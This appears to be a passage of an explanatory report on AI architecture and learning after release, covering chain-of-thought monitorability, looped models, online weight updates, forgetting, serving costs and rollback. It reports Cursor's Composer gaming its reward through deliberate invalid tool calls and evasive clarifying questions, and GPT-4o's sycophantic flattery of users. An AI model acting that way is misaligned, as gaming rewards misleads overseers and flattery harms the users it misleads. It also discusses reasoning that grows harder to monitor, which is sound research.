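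Two months later, the company published a study that gives architecture a role. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), dated 10 November, has Pachocki among its senior authors. It examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data affect two proxies for monitorability, a model's ability without a chain of thought and its control over the chain of thought. Different causes affect different proxies:

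| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Lower perplexity after pretraining | More ability without text |
| Some changes of architecture | More ability without text |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the chain of thought |
| Training on model-generated data | Can increase control over the chain of thought |

*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect but concludes that as its models scale, they will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

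The study fits the system card well, since reinforcement learning can explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and pretraining and architecture can explain how much it does without writing out its reasoning. The study fits *An Alien Mind* less well because the essay leaves out architecture. Looping is an obvious candidate for "some changes" because it adds computation before each token, but the phrase may refer to something else.

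The effects of pretraining and architecture are also hard to separate. *SMELT* found that loops can lower a model's prediction error, and therefore its perplexity, so part of the benefit of looping could look like the benefit of better pretraining. To isolate what loops add to unwritten reasoning, researchers would need to compare a looped model with an unlooped one that has the same perplexity.

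Models would probably be relying less on written reasoning even without looping. draganover compiles evidence that base models with lower perplexity, which every developer tries to achieve, consistently do more without a chain of thought, and treats architectural changes such as looping as a possible further boost. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that UK AISI has seen the trend in its own testing of frontier models, with many of the properties that make models monitorable weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A developer could therefore keep an ordinary architecture, truthfully deny using latent reasoning, and still release a model that does half an hour's work without a chain of thought.

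Astra's no-text horizon probably grew because of both better pretraining and loops, though better pretraining would have lengthened it even without loops. There is little reason to attribute the model's control over its own reasoning to loops.

### Fewer tokens, unknown savings

The unnamed people who described Astra's technique said it lowers costs. Astra's chains of thought are substantially shorter than Sol's at medium reasoning effort, and in one set of OpenAI's coding tests Astra used fewer reasoning tokens at every setting above zero. But more capable models tend to write less anyway, so shorter reasoning is weak evidence that loops are saving money.

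One outside developer used a published result to estimate the saving. In that result, running a block of layers twice improved performance about as much as having 1.38 times as many parameters, so a looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters would perform like an ordinary one with 10 trillion. These sizes are only illustrations, and the developer thought the true multiplier could be anywhere from 1.3 to 1.7.

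The looped model in this example would need 27.5 percent less memory for its weights than the 10-trillion-parameter model it matches. But if it ran all its layers twice, it would do about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 14.5 trillion parameters, or 45 percent more than the model it matches. With a short prompt, it would save computation overall only if it wrote fewer than 69 percent as many tokens. Looping only some of the layers would reduce the extra computation, but perhaps also the benefit. Looping could plausibly lower costs if memory is scarce or if it shortens Astra's reasoning, but a lower price or token count would not prove that looping was responsible.

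Another outside guess is that OpenAI used a design like Recirculation. This would not change the computation needed for pretraining or how fast Astra generates text, but Astra would use more computation when running and take longer to process a prompt. A developer might well accept that for a model that usually receives short prompts and generates long outputs.

### Do other released models loop?

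Nanbeige4.2-3B is the clearest case of recurrent depth outside OpenAI. It runs the same 22 layers twice, and its developers trained it that way from the start on 28 trillion tokens. As far as Raschka knows, it is the first notable open-weight model to use looping. It kept about 75 percent of the token efficiency of a standard architecture. Huginn, Ouro and Loopie also use loops, but they are mainly research models. Nanbeige4.2-3B shows that a developer can use loops in a model meant for general use, but because it has only 3 billion parameters, it is weak evidence of what frontier companies will do.

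OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, run on Astra and so use whatever architecture it has. OpenAI added two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to Astra's system card on 22 September, but the shared name and system card don't show that either model is looped. Pachocki's limit on depth applied to all of OpenAI's frontier models at the time, and a model with no loops would satisfy it.

Some people have also speculated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos loops. A reader of *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* recalled seeing this speculation in April and May 2026 and asked whether anyone had found better evidence or refuted it. The reader mentioned a jump in the model's score on GraphWalks BFS, which tests whether a model can trace connections through a network step by step. Extra depth could help with that, but so could better pretraining or ordinary training on long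 inputs. A high score on one test is far too little evidence to count Mythos as a second case of adoption.

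## Methods for updating a deployed model's weights

The best evidence of online weight updates comes from Cursor, a smaller company that makes a code editor. It trains its models on how programmers respond to them and has released new weights as often as every five hours. The largest developers may have less reason to do the same. Updating a model's weights still tends to damage what it already knows, and on some tasks a model learns more from saved text than from weight updates.

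### How a model can learn from use

The table shows the main methods and where each belongs on the ladder of weight updates.

| Method | What drives the update | Which weights change | How long the change lasts | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on logs | Saved conversations and corrections | All, or an adapter | Until later training overwrites it | Periodic releases or frequent shared updates |
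| Reinforcement learning from users | A score for each response | All, or an adapter | Until later training overwrites it | Periodic releases or frequent shared updates |
| Live adapter | One customer's or user's interactions | A small added set | As long as the operator keeps the adapter | Live updates per user |
| Test-time training | The input the model is working on | Usually a small part | Often until the input ends | Temporary updates |
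| Fast and slow weights | Text as it arrives | Several blocks, each at its own pace | From a few tokens to indefinitely, if saved | Temporary updates, or live updates per user if saved |

The simplest method is to train the model further on logs of its conversations. The developer looks for conversations the model could learn from, such as one in which a programmer rewrote the assistant's function, and pairs each request with the answer the model should have given. Training then makes that answer more probable. The drawback is that somebody has to supply the right answer.

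Reinforcement learning needs only a score, which users provide just by accepting or rejecting what the model offers. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how this works for Tab, a Cursor model that predicts a programmer's next edit. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, its expected reward is

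0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best if it makes a suggestion only when p is above 25 percent.

This method also gives a developer a reason to update often. Each update must be calculated from suggestions that the current model made, so old responses are out of date once the weights change. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users to get data for the next update. By contrast, a developer that trained on written corrections could save them up for months.

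An adapter limits which weights change. In the most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), training leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adjusts two thin matrices, B and A. The model uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter adds 131,072, less than 1 percent of that total.

A system can train an adapter while the model is in use. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) stores interactions and their scores in a buffer, repeatedly draws random batches from it to adjust the adapter, and loads each new version into the running server. Reusing interactions matters because a real user's request happens only once. In one test, keeping interactions for more updates improved results up to 25 updates, but training became unstable beyond that.

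### Weights that change while the model reads

Test-time training updates a model's weights using the input itself, before or while the model answers. Google's Titans design, first published in December 2024, adds a small memory network whose weights change as it processes text, while the rest of the model stays frozen. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, the network learns to associate pieces of the text with one another as they arrive, and its weights change most when the text is surprising. Earlier training determines what the network stores and how quickly it forgets.

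Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) extend this idea to most of the model in *Nested Learning*. They describe an ordinary transformer as one in which attention adapts to every new token but the feedforward blocks, which hold much of the model's long-term knowledge, never change after training. Their design, Hope, replaces those blocks with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. For example, a block that updated every 500 tokens could pick up a new term within a page or two but might soon lose it. One that updated every 10,000 tokens would take longer to learn the term but would keep it for longer.

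In one experiment, models had to learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from text in their input. An ordinary model lost most of its ability in the first language after reading about the second. A version with three update speeds did nearly as well as if it had learned only one language. For some of their tests, Behrouz and colleagues replaced the feedforward blocks of an existing 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained it on another 15 billion tokens, so a developer might not need to train a new model from scratch. The largest model with the full Hope design had only 1.3 billion parameters.

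Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". The Nested Learning tests did not show whether Hope could acquire new skills in realistic settings. Behrouz himself doubted that the work was enough to solve continual learning.

The operator decides whether these changes last. The version of test-time training in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) resets after every input, and its accuracy stayed flat on a task that required picking up a slow trend over several years of company filings. An operator could instead save the fast weights for each user, which would turn a temporary update into a live one.

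### Why new learning overwrites old

*Catastrophic forgetting* happens because a model uses the same weights for many things. Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at zero. The model's answer to one question is *a* + *b*, and the right answer is 2. Training moves both weights to 1. The model's answer to a second question is *a*, and the right answer is 3. Training on this question moves *a* to 3 and leaves *b* at 1, so the answer to the first question is now 4 instead of 2.

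The two lessons are compatible, since a = 3 and b = −1 would answer both questions correctly. But training on the second question alone does not change b.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught 20 invented facts in sequence to Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a new adapter and merged it into the weights before moving on to the next. When they taught every fact by repeating a single statement in two formats, the final model correctly answered 1 percent of questions about the first 19 facts, compared with 46 percent when they used 24 varied examples per fact.

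A follow-up experiment showed that the model's memory of a fact depended on how *later* facts were taught. The researchers taught the model one fact and then ten others, choosing the teaching style separately for the first fact and for the later ten. The table gives the percentage of questions about the first fact that the model still answered correctly.

| How the model learned the first fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
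|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

To make a lesson last, a developer therefore has to teach it well and also control how the model learns everything afterward, which is harder when the later lessons come from users.

A model can retain traces of a fact it seems to have forgotten. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact it had learned by repetition, yet the sentence stating the fact kept a median of 69 percent of the log-probability it had gained in training. Some of the forgotten information may therefore be recoverable, but that doesn't help a user who asks an ordinary question.

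### Can training prevent forgetting?

*Replay* mixes old material into new training. In the two-weight example, alternating between the questions would eventually bring the model to a = 3 and b = −1. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) tests replay while keeping each weight's change small enough that the compressed file the developer ships stays the same. After five more updates, the model trained with replay kept 84.8 percent of what it had learned from its first task, compared with 19.3 percent without replay.

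But the replayed material came from the new tasks, and the model's older abilities still declined. Over a cycle of six tasks, scores fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points on three general benchmarks and by 13.7 on HellaSwag, the common-sense test. When the model learned 3,000 facts in sequence with replay, it recalled 31.0 percent of them, compared with 61.2 percent when it trained on all of them at once.

A developer could also replay general data, but the amount to replay grows as the model learns more. Modern models also go through several stages of training, and replay would have to preserve the results of all of them, as Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*.

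Their alternative is to change very few weights. They replaced one feedforward block in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots, and the model looks up only a few of them for each token. To add a new fact, the method finds the slots that the model uses heavily for that fact but rarely for general text, and updates only the top 500 or so. In the two-weight example, this would be like storing the second answer in a third weight that the first question doesn't use.

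Lin and colleagues taught models 1,000 trivia facts in sequence and then tested them on NaturalQuestions, a set of unrelated general-knowledge questions. Scores fell by 89 percent after ordinary training of all the weights, by 71 percent with a LoRA adapter and by 11 percent with sparse updates. The model with sparse updates also learned at least as many of the new facts as the others. This is one of the strongest results for reducing forgetting, but the model was small and had its memory layer from the start of pretraining. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to already pretrained models and also reports fast learning with little forgetting.

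Reinforcement learning also seems to damage a model's existing abilities less than supervised training does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained many versions of Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. Versions trained by reinforcement learning improved at the new task while their other scores stayed almost unchanged. With supervised training, similar gains came with large losses, especially in mathematics.

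Forgetting seems to depend on how far training moves the model. Reinforcement learning works on answers the model produces, so it favours solutions the model already found fairly likely, whereas supervised training can pull it towards someone else's way of answering. The researchers measured this movement as KL divergence, the difference between the probabilities that the old and new models give to possible answers. It explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting among their language models. In a toy image task, supervised training towards the correct solution closest to the original model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. A developer may therefore get the same protection against forgetting without reinforcement learning if it chooses its training examples well.

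Reinforcement learning is badly suited to teaching new facts, because a model that never guesses a fact can't be rewarded for stating it. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B and finds that GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, updated changed facts without damaging others, though the gains were small. Reinforcement learning also depends on good scores, and GRPO made the model worse on a noisy task, predicting share prices from company filings. Users' reactions are also noisy, so training on them could cause the same problem.

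*Self-distillation* is meant to combine the advantages of both kinds of training. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) propose a version in which one copy of the model sees a worked demonstration and teaches another copy that doesn't. They found that this taught new skills better than supervised training did, with much less forgetting. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that its method balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO did.

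Self-distillation has done less well in other tests. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, models trained by self-distillation retained 13 to 31 percent of the earlier facts, compared with 46 percent for supervised training on varied examples. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* finds that self-distillation worked well for accumulating skills across unrelated subjects but roughly halved the model's score on facts that hadn't changed. That test differed from the original method by using the model's previous version as the teacher. No method has yet done well at everything a deployed assistant would need, and nearly all these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

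### What companies have deployed

Cursor's Tab model is the best-documented case of frequent shared updates. In September 2025 it was handling more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. The new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. These figures imply that users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but saw fewer that they didn't want.

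By March 2026 Cursor was applying the method to Composer, a much more capable model that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) describes a five-hour cycle. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and uses them to adjust all of the model's weights. It then runs its standard tests on the new version and releases it to users if it hasn't become noticeably worse.

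In a test that compared versions on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and delays fell by 10.3 percent. These improvements are modest but could add up over many cycles. The test measured the benefit of training on live use, so it doesn't show how much Cursor would lose by releasing updates monthly. Frequent releases keep the data fresh, which Cursor says makes training easier.

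Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor originally threw out examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, but in both of these exploits the reward had not captured what users wanted.

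Cursor's models depend partly on larger developers. In May 2026 Cursor released Composer 2.5, built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and said it was training another model with SpaceXAI. So the method already works on a large model first developed by another company, and a frontier developer could copy it without a new architecture.

The table places the known cases on the ladder.

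| Product | What changes | How often | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | The shared model | Every 1.5 to 2 hours (2025) | Frequent shared updates |
| Cursor Composer | All weights of the shared model | As often as every five hours (2026) | Frequent shared updates |
| GitHub Copilot's next-edit model | The shared model | Several major updates after launch | Periodic new releases |
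| Gemini on Google's Vertex AI | An adapter | When a customer orders one | Adapters per customer |
| Claude models in Anthropic's API | Nothing behind an existing name | With each new model | Periodic new releases |

GitHub's tools do much the same job as Cursor's Tab. GitHub also uses reinforcement learning to train its next-edit model, but releases new versions only occasionally. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12 percent higher acceptance rate for the company's code-completion model. This shows that a company can improve such a model substantially without changing it every few hours, though the figure isn't directly comparable with Cursor's 28 percent.

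It is not established whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Thinking Machines Lab use frequent shared updates or live updates per user. General accounts from 2026 suggest that they don't. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* says no frontier model can learn in its weights after release, and *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (May 2026) says production assistants overwhelmingly leave each user's weights frozen. But these accounts come from outsiders and don't cover the second half of the year. Research is weak evidence either way. Google researchers developed Titans and Nested Learning, and Meta researchers tested sparse updates, but this work doesn't show that any product uses the techniques.

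None of the products in the table is confirmed to update its weights live for each user. Cursor has said it is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would qualify if they kept learning automatically.

### Are saved notes good enough?

A developer has less reason to update weights if text in the model's input can achieve the same result. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) treats the software around a model, as well as its weights, as a place where learning can accumulate. The most careful direct comparison of the two approaches is *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026). It tested Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four environments: a code repository, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The model could learn from earlier tasks through records of past attempts kept in its input, updates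 to an adapter, or both. Its score counted only attempts at a task made before it had learned from that task.

The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded. The "past attempts" rows use the policy with the highest average, which kept only successful attempts.

| How the model learned | Code | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
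| Weights, by self-distillation | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Weights, by GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Past attempts in the input | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Past attempts and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Text worked far better than weight updates on average, and combining the two gained only 2.2 points over text alone. In the database environment, though, weight updates did about as well as text. That environment had 44 tasks, twice as many as any other, so weight updates might catch up over a longer period of use. The experiment also gave the saved attempts their own space in the input, so they never crowded out the current task.

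The test also favored weight updates because the model made 16 attempts at a time at the same task. GRPO works by comparing several such attempts, but a user normally asks only once, so the method wouldn't work directly on most live conversations.

The two kinds of learning had somewhat different effects. When the model could read past attempts, it spent less time exploring files and documentation, but it also became careless. In the database environment, it increasingly submitted answers without running a query first. Adding GRPO restored much of the checking while keeping the time savings. Weight updates may therefore be more useful for teaching a model good habits than for teaching it where to find information.

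Fallah and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their model, Qwen3-8B, had to keep following a set of rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them, changing tactics as the defender improved. On scenarios it had not yet trained on, Qwen3-8B resisted 61.2 percent of the time after weight updates by self-distillation, and 28.3 percent when it had past examples in its input instead. At the end, it scored 75.2 and 24.1 percent across all the scenarios. The model with examples did slightly worse than one that had learned nothing, which scored 27.2 percent. Examples of old attacks apparently don't help much against an attacker that keeps changing tactics. But this was one narrow task with 100 scenarios, and self-distillation, which did much better than examples here, was the worst method in Mirtaheri and colleagues' comparison.

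Memory stored as text can also lose information. When a conversation grows too long for the model's input, coding assistants usually summarise it, and later summarise the summary. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* finds that after three rounds of summarising, 36.8 percent of the information was left, compared with 80.4 percent when the model learned it through its weights. A product can avoid much of this loss by keeping the original notes in a file and looking them up. Automatically rewriting a model's instructions can also erase earlier gains. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, one such method raised accuracy on financial questions by almost 40 percent, then lost nearly all of that gain when the model moved on to biology.

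More elaborate memory systems don't reliably solve these problems. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models did better with a plain history of their work than with dedicated memory software, but still often failed to reuse what they had learned. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), by contrast, the form of the notes made a large difference. Given four tries at each of 97 tasks, Mistral Large with frozen weights solved 13 at least once without memory, 16 with records of its experience and 32 with instructions drawn from that experience.

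Mistral Large solved 51 tasks when it read notes built up by Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model that itself solved 40 without memory. A practical advantage of text is that a firm can keep its notes when it switches to a new model, whereas an adapter trained for one model generally won't work with another.

Text therefore looks like a good enough substitute for weight updates, for now, when a model needs to learn about a particular firm or user. This weakens the case for live updates per user. Text is a poorer substitute for Cursor's training of Composer. Each round draws on billions of tokens from many programmers, far more than a model can read before answering a request, and much of what the model learns is habits, such as when to edit and when to ask. If frontier developers adopt online weight updates, they seem more likely to start with frequent updates shared across users.

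## The cost of serving, personalising and reversing weight updates

Cost is one reason to expect developers to update a single shared model before they give each user a separate one. A developer can serve many people from one set of weights, while separate weights use more memory, slow the servers and are hard to test. But separate weights are easier to correct, because a developer can delete one user's updates without affecting anyone else's.

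### One copy of the weights, many users

Shared weights are cheap to serve because a chip reads them from memory once for a whole batch of requests. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) says a chip needs tens to hundreds of simultaneous requests to make full use of its memory bandwidth.

A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte. If the model uses all its weights for every token and 256 users share one copy, the chips read 1 terabyte to write one token for each user, but the chips would read 256 terabytes if each user had a separate copy. Storing copies for 100 million users would take 100 exabytes, which rules out full copies for ordinary users.

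An adapter is far smaller. For a weight matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, a rank-16 adapter has 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers. If it covers four such matrices in each of 80 layers, it has

262,144 × 4 × 80 ≈ 83.9 million numbers.

At two bytes each, they take up about 168 megabytes, or 17 petabytes for 100 million users.

The true figure could be several times higher. Common training methods keep two running averages for every number they adjust, which at four bytes each would add 671 megabytes per user unless the provider discarded them between updates. Mixture-of-experts models can also need much bigger adapters, because each expert gets its own. Chen and colleagues report that a rank-64 adapter takes 1.05 gigabytes on Llama 3 70B and 6.18 gigabytes on the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer. At rank 16, the Qwen adapter would take about 1.5 gigabytes, or 155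 petabytes for 100 million users. Adapting only the attention matrices would avoid most of this extra storage.

The cost could also be much lower, because users' adapters have much in common. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) found that 32 directions learned from some users' adapters, 0.8 percent of those available, accounted for 54 to 68 percent of the changes in other users' adapters. The paper's system, LINEUP, shares most of the personalisation across users and trains only eight numbers for each one, compared with 4.19 million for the private adapters tested. It beat those adapters on all 12 measures. But the tasks were fairly narrow, such as predicting a person's ratings, and LINEUP also draws on the user's saved history, so the eight numbers don't replace text memory.

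Two other designs fall in between. *SPRInG* (2026) stores a small adapter and a sample of past text for each user. *User as Engram* (2026) makes small local edits to the weights. Storing these edits for a million users takes about 100 gigabytes, compared with 14.2 terabytes for ordinary personal adapters. The table scales each design to 100 million users, though the last four rows come from models with far fewer than a trillion parameters.

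| Stored for each user | Size per user | 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy of a trillion-parameter model | 1 terabyte | 100 exabytes |
| Rank-16 adapter with its running averages | 839 megabytes | 84 petabytes |
| Rank-16 adapter alone | 168 megabytes | 17 petabytes |
| *SPRInG*'s adapter | 6.2 megabytes | 620 terabytes |
| *SPRInG*'s saved text | 0.3 megabytes | 30 terabytes |
| *User as Engram*'s local edits | 0.1 megabytes | 10 terabytes |
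| LINEUP's eight numbers, at two bytes each | 16 bytes | 1.6 gigabytes |

Storage therefore doesn't look like the main obstacle. Using the adapters is harder.

### Slower batches and cold starts

The simplest way to use an adapter is to merge it into the model's weights. This adds no work when there is only one adapter, but users with different adapters can no longer share a batch. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) instead runs the shared model on the whole batch and adds each adapter's small correction separately. It keeps all the adapters in main memory and copies to the GPU only those that the current batch needs. It handled up to four times as many requests as vLLM, a popular serving system that then had only basic support for adapters.

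Using many different adapters in one batch still slows generation. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) raised the number of different adapters in a batch of 256 requests from 8 to 128. The time to produce one token for every request rose about 2.2-fold, from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds on a 3-billion-parameter model and from 35.7 to 80.0 milliseconds on a 7-billion-parameter one. Personal weights would slow generation further, since a batch of requests from 256 users would need 256 adapters.

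Part of that slowdown is wasted work that better software can remove. In the trillion-parameter example, reading 256 adapters would add only 43 gigabytes to each terabyte of shared weights, or about 4 percent. But the standard software schedules enough work for each adapter to serve all 256 requests, even if only two use it. Matching the work to the number of requests that use each adapter cut the time spent on adapters by about 28 percent. Li and colleagues also switched off some adapters partway through an answer. With both changes, the system handled up to three times as many requests, and accuracy fell by an average of 2.9 percent.

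An adapter that isn't already on the server causes a longer delay. In *MinT*, Mind Lab (2026) built a catalogue of a million adapters for a 30-billion-parameter model, but one server kept only a few hundred ready for use, and no test batch used more than 64. Missing adapters loaded one after another at about 1.4 seconds each, so the last of 16 was ready after 23 seconds. Loading also disrupted other users. When 16 new adapters arrived while the server was busy, the 95th-percentile wait for a first token among existing users rose from 0.5 to 20.8 seconds. Mind Lab avoided this disruption by loading new adapters in the background before making them available, which took almost seven minutes for 32 adapters.

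Live updates would make loading a constant problem because every update creates a new file. A coding assistant that learned from each accepted suggestion might need to reload its adapter many times a day. The provider could instead update the adapter overnight with the day's lessons, but then the assistant would repeat a mistake until the next morning unless it also kept notes.

These costs are falling. Chen and colleagues moved the adapters to a separate server and handled about three times as many requests within the same time limits. Per-user weights are probably affordable for customers who pay enough, so adoption would depend on what those customers gain from them.

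### What users and firms want remembered

Companies want AI that learns from their work. An MIT report from August 2025 found that AI projects fell short at 95 percent of the companies it covered, and attributed this to a "learning gap" in both the tools and the organisations (Fortune, 2025). According to Rossman Partners' *State of AI Report by MIT*, 66 percent of executives wanted AI that learns from feedback and 63 percent wanted AI that retains context. One interviewee complained that a tool "doesn't retain knowledge of client preferences or learn from previous edits" (Campus Technology, *MIT Report*, 2025).

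Client preferences would fit in a file of notes. Learning from edits is harder because an editor's taste is difficult to put into words, but an assistant can still save examples. None of these people asked for weight updates in particular, so the survey is evidence of demand for memory in general.

Giving a model information as text works less well when a firm's work depends on a system the model has never seen. The business software company C3 AI has its own type system, which does not appear in public training data. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that models passed 11 percent of the company's coding tests when they could only look up the relevant documents. Agents and tools raised this to around 60 percent, but each response took about two minutes. Training on the firm's own material could make such a model better and faster, but it can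 also weaken other abilities. This happened at Thomson Reuters, where simple adapters improved only the tasks they were meant for, so the company moved to much heavier training of an open model.

Microsoft sells this kind of customisation. Its *Don’t rent a generic model. Tune your own* says that a model tuned for AT&T analyses 5G networks at a fiftieth of the cost of GPT-6.1 Sol and does better on held-out tests. In its June announcement, Microsoft (2026) also quotes the accounting firm EY, which plans to give a tuned tax agent to 75,000 staff. The vendor chose these examples, but they suggest that trained weights can be worth a lot to a large firm with a repetitive, specialised task.

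OpenAI, by contrast, is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, it closed the service to new customers on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it cut off customers who had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting training jobs from everyone else. Tessl, a software company, notes that OpenAI was still comparing fine-tuning to a tailored suit in 2025. Tessl says OpenAI made the decision because newer models make fine-tuning less necessary. A developer that is ending even occasional training for individual customers seems unlikely to offer them weights that update live.

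A fine-tuned OpenAI model also works only until the company retires its base model. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, a model dated April 2025, so customers could use them for 18 months at most. To tune a replacement, a customer needs the original examples, and so has to keep the text even after training on it.

Some firms may not want a model that changes often. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) describes a survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of those whose company had replaced the model in a working product in the past year, 70 percent said it took a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and 13 percent said it took almost none. A small update would disrupt a product much less than a new model would, but updates would come far more often. Cursor can release new weights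 every five hours partly because it also controls the editor around the model. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models to companies that have built their own software on them, and those companies have good reason to want a model that stays the same.

The case for live weight updates is weak for individual users. It is stronger for firms, but they are buying occasional training jobs on data they have selected rather than live updates.

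### Undoing a lesson

How hard it is to undo a lesson depends on where the developer has stored it.

| Where the lesson is | How to undo it | What else goes |
|---|---|---|
| A saved note | Delete the note and any summaries of it | Nothing |
| One user's adapter | Load an earlier version | Everything that user's adapter has learned since |
| A shared model | Restore an earlier checkpoint | Every improvement since, for all users |
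| One person's data within a shared model | Retrain from a checkpoint that predates the data | Nothing in principle, but the developer must redo every later update |

A provider can undo changes to an adapter only if it keeps earlier versions. *MinT* saves each exported version as a fixed file that the operator can return to. Keeping 30 versions of a 168-megabyte adapter for each of 100 million users would take about 500 petabytes, so a provider would probably save versions less often or only for paying firms.

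Removing one person's data from shared weights is the hardest case. At one update every five hours, a model goes through more than 400 updates in three months. To remove data used in the first, a developer has to go back to the checkpoint before it and repeat the later updates. Even that may not remove all of the data's influence, because with Cursor's method, all the later training data came from models that the deleted data had influenced. The developer could discard the later data too, but would then have none left from those three months to retrain on.

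Training the model to stop giving the unwanted answer takes less compute, but it may leave traces of the information, as forgetting did in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known reversal shows how user feedback can make a model worse, and how long a simple rollback takes. On 24 April 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

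By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back first, and The Decoder (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected to finish restoring it for paying users later on 29 April.

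OpenAI's first explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later said that the update had combined several changes that each looked good individually, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

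OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. The release process included no test for sycophancy, the other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

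This was a periodic release, not an online weight update, and one of only five major updates in the model's first year. With a five-hour cycle, OpenAI would have shipped about nine more versions in the two days it spent monitoring the new one, each trained partly on approval of the one before. OpenAI would also have found it harder to choose which version to restore, because a model that grows slightly more flattering with each update has no obvious last good checkpoint.

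Personal adapters would have complicated the rollback further. An adapter is trained for one particular set of weights, and *MinT* checks that they match before loading the adapter. If millions of users had adapters trained on the new GPT-4o, OpenAI would have had to discard or retrain them, or keep the faulty model running.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

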